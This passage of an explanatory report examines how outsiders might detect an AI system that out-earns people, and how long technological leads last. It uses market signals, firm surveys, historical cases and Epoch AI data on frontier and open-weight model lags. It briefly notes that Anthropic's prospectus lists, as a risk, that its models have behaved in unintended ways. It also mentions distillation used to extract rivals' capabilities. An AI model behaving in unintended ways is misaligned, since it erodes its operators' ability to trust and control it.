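Investors may also gain little from being right. An investor who bets on human extinction cannot spend the winnings, and one who bets on extreme abundance gets money when it is least useful. The bet could also lose money for years, and a trader who had borrowed to make it might have to close it before it paid off. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish point out that an investor can sell earlier, as soon as other investors reach the same view and interest rates rise. This works only if that happens while there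 is still time to spend the money.

The formula also treats everyone as sharing equally in the growth, but most of the gains might go to the few people who own the AI systems. Workers who expected to lose their wages would save more, which would push interest rates down. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) starts from a similar point but finds that rates rise well before advanced AI exists. In its model, people who are wealthier when the AI arrives get control of more of it, so everyone competes to build up wealth beforehand and will lend only at high rates. Whether interest rates rise or fall in advance therefore depends on who people think will profit.

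In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields on ordinary government bonds, inflation-protected bonds and corporate bonds fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. In their model, a fall means that investors either expected slower growth in consumption or thought extreme outcomes, good or bad, had become less likely.

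This is the opposite of what should happen if each new model convinced investors that transformative AI was closer. But investors may have expected even better models, which would make the releases mildly disappointing. The test also has to find a small effect in noisy data. If yields typically move by 0.06 percentage points a day, they drift by about 0.23 points over 15 trading days for reasons unrelated to AI. With 16 releases, the average change would then need to be about 0.12 points to reach a t-statistic of 2. A few unrelated central bank announcements in the same weeks could produce much of that.

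Bond yields were rising in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic filed to list its shares. The rise doesn't settle the question either, because AI companies were borrowing heavily to build data centres, and such borrowing raises interest rates whether or not the investment pays off.

The interest-rate test is nearly useless for detecting a single system that out-earns people, because it measures whether investors expect the whole economy to change. A developer could make $10 billion a year by trading without changing anyone's reasons to save.

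### Surveys of firms

Official statistics and large surveys arrive later but cover far more of the economy. The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. By the summer of 2026 about 22 per cent did, up from 18 per cent eight months earlier. The results are delayed by only a few weeks, but the survey counts a bakery that writes advertisements with a chatbot the same as a company that lets AI agents run its purchasing. It measures how far the use of AI has spread and contains almost no information about earnings.

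McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, comes closer. Among firms with revenue above $1 billion, 40 per cent were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27 per cent a year before. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit was flat at 37 per cent. This suggests that firms adopted agents faster than they learned to make money from them, but the average effect could still have grown, because a firm whose profit rose by 1 per cent because of AI gives the same answer as one whose profit doubled. McKinsey also relies on executives' reports, and many executives can't separate the effect of AI from other changes that year.

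Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang measured what software developers produced with AI. According to their results, which MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match. The gap makes sense if writing code is only part of the work. For example, if coding takes 36 per cent of the effort behind a release, AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, and testing, design and everything else take as long as before, releases rise by 30 per cent. Downloads may not rise at all if users have no more time to try new programs.

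Anthropic's filing shows a similar contrast between growth in code and growth in revenue. Its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, Mint reports. Revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year. The periods differ, and revenue depends on much more than code, but an outsider who used code volume to measure earning power would have been badly misled.

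### Why output statistics lag

The economic historian Paul David explained in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) why a major technology can take decades to show up in productivity. Electric power stations opened in New York and London in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors still provided less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. The large gains in manufacturing productivity came in the 1920s.

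Steam-powered factories had one large engine, which drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners who switched to electricity often began by replacing the engine with a large electric motor and keeping the shafts. This saved some fuel but left the work organised as before. The bigger gains came when each machine had its own small motor, because the owner could then arrange machines in the order of the work, stop one without stopping the others, and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. Getting these gains meant building new factories, which few owners would do while the old ones still made money.

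AI may spread faster than electricity did, since a firm can start using a model without replacing a building. But the firm still has to decide who checks the model's work, who is responsible for its mistakes, and which jobs to reorganise around it. Meanwhile, it pays for both the AI and the reorganisation, and its measured productivity may even fall.

Statisticians would miss a successful AI trading system because GDP counts goods and services produced and excludes gains from buying an asset and selling it for more. If the system took $10 billion from other traders in a year, GDP would record little of it. Tax on those gains might show up in corporate tax receipts, but it would be combined with the taxes of thousands of other companies.

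### Whether any signal would produce agreement

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no sign would make people agree that AGI was close. He began with an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Of the students who were alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke, compared with only 10 per cent of those who sat with two actors who ignored it.

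Yudkowsky interprets this as people looking to others to decide whether they may react. A fire alarm is useful mainly because everyone hears it and knows that leaving won't look foolish, rather than because it proves there is a fire. He argued that AGI has no equivalent, since experts can always explain an impressive result as a narrow trick, and even the people building a technology may misjudge how close it is. Wilbur Wright later recalled telling his brother in 1901, two years before their first powered flight, that people would not fly for fifty years.

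Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasting, replied in *Beyond Fire Alarms* (2021) that people act together against many dangers without a single alarm, as evidence builds up and respected people speak out. Others reply that weaker but profitable systems would come first and serve as a warning. Both replies allow for gradual agreement, whereas Yudkowsky mainly denied that one event would produce it.

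Later events support Grace on whether people can voice concern and Yudkowsky on whether they agree. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and the heads of the leading developers signed a public statement that AI could cause human extinction, so people who worry about this no longer have to fear looking foolish. In 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of advanced models. The first of the 88 risks listed in the company's prospectus is that its models have behaved in unintended ways and may do so again. Investors read that document and bought $81.3 billion of shares, the largest initial public offering ever.

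They may have judged the danger small, or expected to make money either way. Readers who did worry had the opposite complaint about the filing. Mowshowitz thought it played the danger down and concluded that Anthropic would not slow development unless the rest of the industry did too. On the day trading began, Amodei promised the company would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe.

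A company's earnings are relatively hard to dispute because auditors check its accounts. But auditors don't establish whether an AI system or the people using it earned the money.

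## How long technological leads have lasted

Once outsiders know that an AI system out-earns people, its owner stays ahead only until someone else builds one as good. Researchers have measured leads in many other technologies, but in four different ways: as the time until a rival learns of an innovation, a rival matches it, the pioneer loses the market, or most countries use the technology.

The four can differ widely for a single product. *Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) reports that Remington Rand was the first company to sell a mainframe computer, in 1951, and that IBM made its first sale in 1953 and dominated the market by 1955. Remington Rand had a rival after two years and lost the market after four, while many countries still had few computers decades later.

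### How soon rivals find out

In a 1985 study of 100 American firms, the economist Edwin Mansfield found that rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. They generally knew in detail how it worked within about a year. *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 2012) counts that year from the product's introduction. If development takes three years, rivals typically know about the project at least 18 months before the product goes on sale.

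Lieberman and Montgomery list several ways in which such knowledge spreads: employees change firms, researchers publish, customers talk, and engineers take products apart or tour each other's plants. Von Hippel (1988), in *The Sources of Innovation*, adds that much of what engineers need is too specialised to appear in any publication, so they have to work it out themselves or ask someone who knows, often at a competing firm. He argued that firms can gain from such exchanges when the know-how gives them little advantage over each other, so engineers have less reason to share a secret that gives their firm a decisive advantage.

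Mansfield's averages are probably too short for a developer that uses its system only for trading, since rivals can't buy and examine the system. DeepMind's trading project, for example, stayed out of the press for about ten years.

Using a rival's knowledge takes longer than hearing about it. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* reports that the most common delay before one firm's work cites another's was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. These figures are consistent with Mansfield's, because a citation appears only after the second firm has done and published its own work.

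Firms still rely on secrecy even though it often fails. In *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000) reported a 1994 survey of 1,478 research laboratories in US manufacturing about how they protected the profits from their inventions. They found that firms tended to emphasise secrecy and a head start most, and that patents came last in the majority of industries. An earlier survey of research executives by Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) also found that a head start mattered in more industries than patents did.

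The answers record what firms emphasise, not how well it works. But they make sense if a secret only has to last until the next product is ready. A patent also requires the inventor to publish how the invention works, so it would be a poor choice for the owner of a secret trading system.

### How soon rivals catch up

In a 1981 study, Mansfield found that imitators had duplicated 60 per cent of patented innovations within four years of their introduction. Copying cost about 65 per cent of what the pioneer had spent. If the chance of duplication was the same every year, it was about 20 per cent, and half of the innovations had been duplicated after about three years. The other 40 per cent took more than four years to duplicate or were never duplicated, so leads of that length were fairly common.

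Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, measured the time between the first sale of a new product and the entry of competitors for 46 major innovations. The average fell from almost 33 years at the start of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for innovations from 1967 to 1986. They attribute the decline largely to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms, and partly to growing markets, which gave more firms a reason to enter.

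That decline amounts to a halving about every 23 years. At that rate, the average would now be about nine months. The decline need not have continued, and a few very long monopolies can skew an average over so few innovations. However, Lieberman and Montgomery cite a 2003 study in which followers entered faster in more recent product categories.

A competitor can also enter the market before it matches the pioneer, because a firm counts as a competitor from the day it sells its first product, even if that product is much worse than the pioneer's. So the 3.4 years is closer to a lower limit on the pioneer's lead, as defined here, than to an estimate of it.

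### How soon pioneers lose the market

Surveys of companies once suggested that market pioneers held a large share of their markets, about 29 per cent on average. Golder and Tellis suspected that this figure was too high, because the surveys included only surviving firms and let managers decide whether their own firm was a pioneer. In the main database, 52 per cent of firms called themselves pioneers.

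Golder and Tellis studied about 500 brands in 50 product categories, using 450 articles and 125 books to find what people had written at the time. Magazines from the 1960s, for example, described the restaurant chain Howard Johnson's as the pioneer of franchising and the most fabulous success in its industry, a description a modern reader would expect to be about McDonald's.

For 36 of the categories, they could identify the first firm to sell the product and follow what happened to it:

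| | First firm to sell | Leader in the early growth phase |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped selling under its original brand | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still led the market | 11% | 53% |

The early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers, or five years in categories that began after the Second World War. In those newer categories, the typical pioneer led the market for five years. The average was 12 years because a few pioneers led for much longer.

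The older surveys left out failed firms, which accounts for about half of the difference. Surviving pioneers had an average market share of 19 per cent, but the average falls to 10 per cent when failed pioneers are counted as zero. Golder and Tellis suspect that much of the rest of the difference comes from successful latecomers that mistakenly describe themselves as pioneers. For example, MITS sold a personal computer before Apple did, though many people believe Apple's was the first.

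The 47 per cent failure rate comes from only 36 categories, so its margin of error would be about 16 percentage points even if the categories were a random sample. They were not random. Golder and Tellis chose two of their three groups of categories in ways that favoured pioneers, and in the third group 53 per cent of pioneers failed.

The definitions of "pioneer" and "failure" are easier to dispute. Golder and Tellis treat Xerox as a latecomer to copying machines, while Lieberman and Montgomery regard it as the pioneer of plain-paper copying. A critic quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1996) thought the 47 per cent failure rate too high because many start-ups close by selling themselves at a profit.

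Profit matters more than market share to the owner of a system that out-earns people. Lieberman and Montgomery cite a 2003 study by William Boulding and Markus Christen, who found that pioneers were more profitable than followers for the first 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that. The data came from the same survey of surviving firms that Golder and Tellis criticise, so the finding covers only pioneers that survived.

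Customers can also stay with a pioneer even when its product is easy to copy. Almost any financial firm can offer a money market fund, which invests in safe short-term debt, but the first firm to offer a new type had an average market share of 29.2 per cent, compared with 19.2 for the second and 5.7 for the third. This fits the earlier argument that a developer with close rivals may do better by selling its system than by using it to trade.

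In some industries, companies must compete for the lead again with every new generation of products. Franco, Sarkar and colleagues (2009) found that in such industries, early entry helped only pioneers with strong technical abilities. Samsung was first with several successive generations of memory chips. Each time, it earned high profits before rivals arrived and spent them on developing the next generation. Digital Equipment Corporation pioneered the minicomputer but failed when personal computers replaced minicomputers.

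Frontier AI developers face the same choice on a shorter cycle, since Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old. Samsung's example suggests that a company can stay ahead for a long time through a series of short leads, if it keeps finding the next improvement first. The Medallion fund seems to have stayed ahead for a similar reason.

### How long before most countries use a technology

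In their 2010 article *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied the spread of 15 technologies across 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. They estimated when each country first adopted a technology by looking at how its use there grew afterward. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The average delay ranged from roughly a decade for the internet to more than a century for steamships, and newer technologies generally spread faster.

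This figure is very weak evidence of how long an inventor stays ahead of its closest rival. Several countries were building steamships within a few years of each other, long before the average country had any. The figure also measures only the start of adoption, and widespread use within a country takes longer.

The 45-year figure is more relevant to how soon the public would see an AI system's effects. But people in most countries can open an account with a new online service on the day it launches, so the delay before first use could be close to zero.

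### Famous leads and how they ended

The statistical studies mostly cover products that companies sold openly. Leads in secret or military technologies are harder to count, so the evidence consists of individual cases:

| Technology | First success | Rival's success | Lead | What ended or preserved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porcelain | China, by the 9th century | Saxony, 1708 | Over 800 years | Experiments paid for by a ruler |
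| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years | A state programme, helped by spies |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 or November 1955 | 9 months or 3 years | A rival programme already under way |
| Public-key cryptography | British intelligence, 1973–74 | American academics, 1976–77 | 2 to 4 years | Independent discovery |
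| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML, in mass production by 2019 | None | 7 years so far | Specialised suppliers, know-how and export controls |

**Porcelain.** For most of those 800 years, few Europeans tried to make porcelain. A workshop in Florence produced a softer imitation from about 1575, so the serious effort took closer to 130 years. Ehrenfried Walther von Tschirnhaus and Johann Friedrich Böttger succeeded through systematic experiments paid for by Augustus the Strong, the ruler of Saxony.

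Europeans took more than a century to discover how to make porcelain. Augustus founded a factory at Meissen in 1710 and guarded its methods closely, even keeping Böttger in custody. But a rival factory opened in Vienna in 1718 and hired people who had worked at Meissen, so the discoverers kept the methods to themselves for less than ten years.

The Soviet Union knew of the American atomic bomb project years before the first test. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb in secret. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, later gave Soviet intelligence details of the design, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied the American one.

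Even with the American design, the Soviet Union needed four years to build an atomic bomb, largely because it had to find uranium and build reactors to make plutonium. The historian David Holloway estimated that spying saved it one or two years. In 1948 the Central Intelligence Agency thought the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953, which overestimated the American lead by about four years.

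How long the United States led in hydrogen bombs depends on which Soviet device counts as a match. The American device of 1952 was the size of a small building, and no aircraft could carry it. The Soviet device of August 1953 was small enough to drop from an aircraft, but was far less powerful and got only a small part of its energy from fusion. The Soviet Union tested a design comparable to the American one in November 1955.

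**Public-key cryptography** lets two people communicate secretly without first sharing a secret key. James Ellis proposed the idea at the British intelligence agency GCHQ in 1970, and his colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson found practical methods in 1973 and 1974. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published an equivalent of Williamson's method in 1976. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman developed an equivalent of Cocks's method in 1977.

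GCHQ kept its discovery secret until 1997, but it had lost its lead two decades earlier, when mathematicians elsewhere independently solved the same problem with the same tools. GCHQ had made little practical use of the discovery, so it gained almost nothing from being first.

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the smallest features of advanced chips. Its Japanese competitors, Nikon and Canon, gave up on the technique. Each machine has about 100,000 parts, and some suppliers, such as the mirror maker Zeiss, also have no comparable competitor. A rival would have to reproduce much of this supplier network as well as the machine.

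Waiting for other companies slowed ASML down too. Lieberman and Montgomery cite a study of earlier lithography tools in which pioneers failed if other companies' masks and light-sensitive chemicals were not ready. Since 2019 the Dutch government has stopped ASML from selling its extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype that produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made working chips.

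### Bostrom's table of strategic technologies

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* has a table of the years in which countries acquired various strategic technologies. These are the first two countries for each:

| Technology | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 4 years |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 1 year |
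| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 1 year |
| Long-range ballistic missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 1 year |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | Under 1 year |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 5 years |

Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a guide to the chapter, summarises the gaps as a few months to a few years. The missile dates are for weapons in service. If the first successful long-range flight counts instead, the Soviet Union led, with a test in August 1957.

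All six rows describe the same two rivals, which both spent enormous sums to avoid falling behind. Other countries were much slower. China first sent a person into space in 2003, 42 years after the Soviet Union. A lead over the closest rival can therefore be short while a lead over everyone else lasts for decades.

### Why a monopoly need not bring dominance

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, but it had very few. According to the historian David Alan Rosenberg, it had nine in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. The bombs were stored unassembled, and a team of 39 men needed more than two days to put one together. Only about 30 aircraft could drop them, and Soviet fighters and anti-aircraft guns would have shot down some of those.

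The American nuclear monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from backing a communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948 or blockading West Berlin that June. The bombs may have discouraged it from going further, though this is hard to establish. But the United States could not dictate Soviet policy, and by the time it could produce bombs in large numbers, it no longer had a monopoly.

Scott Alexander argues in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* (Astral Codex Ten) that most civilian inventions gave their home countries little lasting power. Thomas Edison grew rich from electricity, and Karl Benz and Henry Ford from cars, but all developed countries now have both technologies, and neither changed the overall balance of power.

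Alexander thinks people remember the race for nuclear weapons because a country either has them or doesn't. When the United States built stealth bombers, its rivals had somewhat worse aircraft. He thinks a country two years behind in AI would likewise have somewhat worse AI, unless AI began to improve itself extremely fast.

A somewhat worse system is a small handicap for most purposes, but a large one in a race like high-frequency trading. Even if Alexander is right about the balance of power between countries, a slight lead could still determine who makes the money.

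Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed to Grace's guide, gives an economic reason why technologies spread. A technology is more useful when more people use it, so a small group with an invention can usually earn more by selling or leasing it than by keeping it. War is an exception, because a sale may strengthen an enemy. Christiano doesn't discuss financial trading, but it is another exception, because customers would compete with the seller for the same profits.

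### Whether imitation is getting harder or easier

Agarwal and Gort's data suggest that imitation became much easier during the twentieth century. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue the opposite for advanced weapons in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019). They reason that modern weapons have so many interacting parts that a small error in one can ruin the whole weapon. Much of the knowledge needed to avoid such errors is tacit, meaning experienced people have it but nobody has written it down. A spy can steal the drawings of a jet engine without learning how to make its turbine blades reliably.

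Gilli and Gilli compare two attempts to match a rival's weapon. Britain's battleship *Dreadnought*, which made older battleships obsolete, entered service in December 1906. Germany had a comparable ship in service in October 1909, less than three years later. The American F-22 stealth fighter entered service in December 2005, and China's J-20 followed in 2017, more than 11 years later. The first J-20s used Russian engines, and Gilli and Gilli doubted that the J-20 matched the F-22 even then.

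Two races can't establish a trend, and these two differ in more than the complexity of the weapons. Germany in 1906 was already one of the world's leading industrial powers, while China in 2005 was still building up its aircraft industry. China may have taken eleven years partly because it started so far behind, so it could have needed less time to catch up with the next American fighter.

The two findings could also both be true, because Agarwal and Gort measured how soon a competitor sold anything in the same category, while Gilli and Gilli asked how soon a rival equalled the best. More firms may be entering new fields quickly while fewer reach the frontier. The innovations Agarwal and Gort studied also date from 1986 or earlier, and they were products that competitors could buy and take apart, which is not possible with an F-22.

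Rivals to an AI system that out-earns people would have to meet a higher standard in trading than in freelance work, because the second-best trading system may earn little. In freelance work, a rival would only have to satisfy clients at a competitive price, so even a somewhat worse system could take much of the leader's income.

### The leads that people remember

Famous cases make leads look longer than they usually were. Suppose 90 out of 100 technologies had a lead of one year and ten had a lead of ten years. The average lead would be 1.9 years. If historians wrote about all ten long leads but only nine of the short ones, the average among the famous cases would be 5.7 years.

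The table of cases above has this problem. It includes porcelain and ASML because their leads were exceptional, while people rarely write about the hundreds of products that a competitor matched within a year. The statistical studies are a better guide to typical leads, although they too cover only products important enough to leave a record.

Secrecy causes an error in the opposite direction. If GCHQ had never released its papers, historians would date public-key cryptography to 1976 and would not know that GCHQ had been ahead. Trading firms that made money for ten years from a method no one else knew may be missing from every dataset.

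### Which leads AI resembles

Theft of a trained AI model would end its developer's lead much faster than theft of the atomic bomb design ended the American lead. The Soviet Union had much of that design by 1945 but still needed four years to build the factories and make the nuclear material. A trained model is a file that a computer can copy in hours, and a thief with suitable computers could use it at once.

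The ability to copy an AI system also makes a lead more valuable while it lasts. The United States had to build each bomb separately, so its nuclear monopoly began with almost no bombs. An AI developer could run thousands of copies of its system on the day training finished, if it had enough chips.

Chips are the part of AI most like ASML's machines, and they are made with those machines. A rival without enough advanced chips might know how to train a better model but be unable to do it. But this protects the leader only against rivals that lack chips, and other frontier developers buy them from many of the same suppliers. A system used mainly for trading might also need few chips to run, in which case a thief could profit from it without a large data centre.

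Training a leading model also takes tacit knowledge, such as which data to use and how to rescue a training run that goes wrong. If this knowledge is as hard to transfer as the skill of making turbine blades, outsiders could stay years behind. But a finished model contains the results of that skill, so a thief can use them without understanding how the developer got them, whereas stealing an aircraft engine doesn't enable the thief to make another.

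People with this tacit knowledge can also change employers. The Meissen porcelain factory lost its secret to Vienna this way in under ten years, even though Saxony's ruler could imprison people. An AI developer can offer high pay and enforce confidentiality agreements, but its researchers are free to leave, and a rival may need only a few hints about which approach worked.

Public-key cryptography may be the closest parallel for rivals that catch up without stealing the leader's secrets or hiring its staff. American academics independently matched GCHQ's work within a few years. Frontier developers already train similar general models, so one of them could also match the leader within a few years, or much sooner if it starts close behind.

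## How far the leading AI developer is ahead, and how rivals catch up

Leads are easier to measure in AI than in most technologies because developers release new models every few weeks and outsiders test them at once. In the first half of 2026, the closest rival to OpenAI matched OpenAI's best public models after about three months. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, took longer. These figures leave out models that developers keep private, which would include a secret trading system.

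### Measuring a lead in months

Analysts can measure a developer's lead by how long the first rival takes to match its score. One suitable scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research institute Epoch AI publishes and which combines more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on the index, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI calculates that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

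OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, which scored 156.2, on 5 February 2026. No open-weight model reached that score until 16 July, when the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which scored 157.3. OpenAI's lead over open-weight models was 161 days. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights only at the end of July, so people who wanted to run it on their own machines would have to wait about two more weeks.

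The gap in capability on 16 July leads to a similar estimate. The best model that day was Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5, about five points above Kimi K3. At 14 points a year, that is 4.4 months of progress. But a day earlier the best open-weight model was GLM-5.2, at 152.0, and the gap was about nine months, so a comparison on any single day can be misleading.

The scores are also uncertain. The 90 per cent interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7, a range equal to more than four months of progress, so the uncertainty in one model's score can be as large as the lead.

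Epoch AI reduces both problems by averaging over many days and allowing for margins of error. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than it. The average lag was four months, up from Epoch AI's earlier estimate of three months for January 2023 to October 2025. If the open-weight model has to score higher than the older leader, not just statistically close to it, the 2026 lag rises to six months.

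### The closest rivals

GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, from 14 March 2023 until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. Epoch AI counted 17 leading models from then until June 2026, and they stayed at the top for a median of about seven weeks.

The number of models that have held first place makes the competition look closer than it was, because OpenAI's new models often replaced its own earlier ones. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, OpenAI held first place for 596 of the 635 days between 12 September 2024 and 9 June 2026. Google held it twice, for 16 and 23 days.

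A developer can stay in first place for months while its rivals are only weeks behind. The same data show how long others took to match each OpenAI model that led between December 2025 and June 2026:

| OpenAI model | Release date | Score | First match by another developer | First match by an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 | 126 days (Claude Opus 4.7) | 217 days (Kimi K3) |
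| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 | 112 days (Claude Opus 4.8) | 161 days (Kimi K3) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 | 96 days (Claude Fable 5) | None by 1 September (180 days) |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 | 47 days (Claude Fable 5) | None by 1 September (131 days) |

Anthropic was the first rival to match all four, after an average of 95 days. Individual rows are less reliable than the average. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.1 points below GPT-5.2 Pro. If that had counted as a match, the 126-day lag would have been 56 days. Epoch AI also recalculates the index as new results arrive. Claude Fable 5 was slightly behind GPT-5.5 Pro in the early July data and slightly ahead in the September data.

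### Why estimates differ

Estimates of how far the same model lags behind the frontier can differ by months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model from April 2026, was about eight months behind. The UK AI Security Institute compared it with a model released only five months earlier.

The rule for what counts as a match could explain much of this difference. V4 Pro scored 149.2 on the ECI, just below GPT-5. If only a higher score counts, V4 Pro matched the best model available before GPT-5, which came out eight and a half months before V4 Pro. If a statistical tie counts, V4 Pro probably also matched GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro. No model clearly beat those two until 18 November 2025, so the lag falls to about five months.

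The measured gap also depends on the kind of test. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, UK AISI gave models 70 short cybersecurity tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. The institute also had models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that it estimated would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on that task as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

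UK AISI concluded from these results that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models through most of 2025. The network attack is weaker evidence than the short tasks because the institute has only a few such simulations. The estimate also covers only cyber tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of understanding photographs of furniture assembly, on which open-weight models trailed by about seven months.

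A model with a good average score can still have a serious weakness. Kimi K3 was about five months behind on the ECI, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it did much worse at turning known software flaws into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, while the top US models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

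Public benchmarks probably make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. Epoch AI notes that these models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise their scores on public ones.

### The gap in December 2026

Reports from the autumn of 2026 seem to contradict each other. In September Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones by 4.4 months, using METR's data on the length of tasks that AI models can complete half the time. Mozilla also calculated that this length was doubling every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, according to the Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. At those rates, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months. Mozilla campaigns for open models,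 and its chief technology officer described the report as partly advocacy.

On 5 October an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence reported that the best Chinese models trailed US models by only 3 per cent on the benchmark LiveBench, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* gives the scores as 81.1 for the Chinese models and 83.4 for the US models. Only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese. The gap in scores doesn't show how much time Chinese developers would need to catch up, since the last few points on a test may be much harder to gain than the earlier ones.

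By late November the gap seemed to be widening. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, in Tom's Hardware, reported that China's lag could grow to nine months. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. In September Mozilla had found a gap of only three points on that index between the best closed and open models, but Artificial Analysis has since changed its tests, which may account for some of the increase.

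The nine-month figure is partly a forecast of what might happen if Chinese developers lose access to chips and to their rivals' answers. The same article cites an Epoch AI comparison that put GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, which is probably the best current estimate for leading Chinese open-weight models. Qian similarly argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently shown Chinese models months behind, despite frequent claims that China is catching up.

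Rankings change faster than these lags do. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

### How rivals catch up

Rivals can learn from published research. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, in a 2017 paper, and OpenAI used that design for its GPT models. Developers have since become more secretive. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, training data or the computing power used to train it.

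Employees take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and three years later its Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's long lead. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was almost 12 ECI points behind the leader in April 2025. Meta then hired researchers from its main rivals, and its Muse Spark was only 6 points behind in April 2026. Meta was also spending heavily on chips, so the hiring may not explain all of the improvement.

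A developer can also train its model on the answers of a rival's model, which is called distillation. It sends the rival's model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This is cheaper than working out good answers from scratch, but it requires access to the better model.

On 8 September 2026, three US agencies, including the FBI, accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from US models in this way. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that much of China's apparent progress depends on such extraction. Several leading Chinese developers deny it. The committee wants tougher measures against these companies, so its finding needs independent support. The revenue that Anthropic attributes to customers who broke its terms is evidence that extraction is common, but not that it explains most of the progress.

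The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so badly at exploiting software flaws. If US models refuse most requests for help with such attacks, a rival has few good answers to copy.

Theft could give a rival the whole model. In 2023 Meta gave selected researchers the weights of its LLaMA models, and someone posted them online about a week later. Those models were far from the frontier, and no one is publicly known to have stolen a leading developer's best model. But thieves have taken designs and methods. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about Google's AI computing systems to benefit Chinese companies.

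Rivals may also reach the same ability independently. OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day, with scores 1.2 points apart. Neither company could have copied the other's finished model, though both drew on years of shared research.

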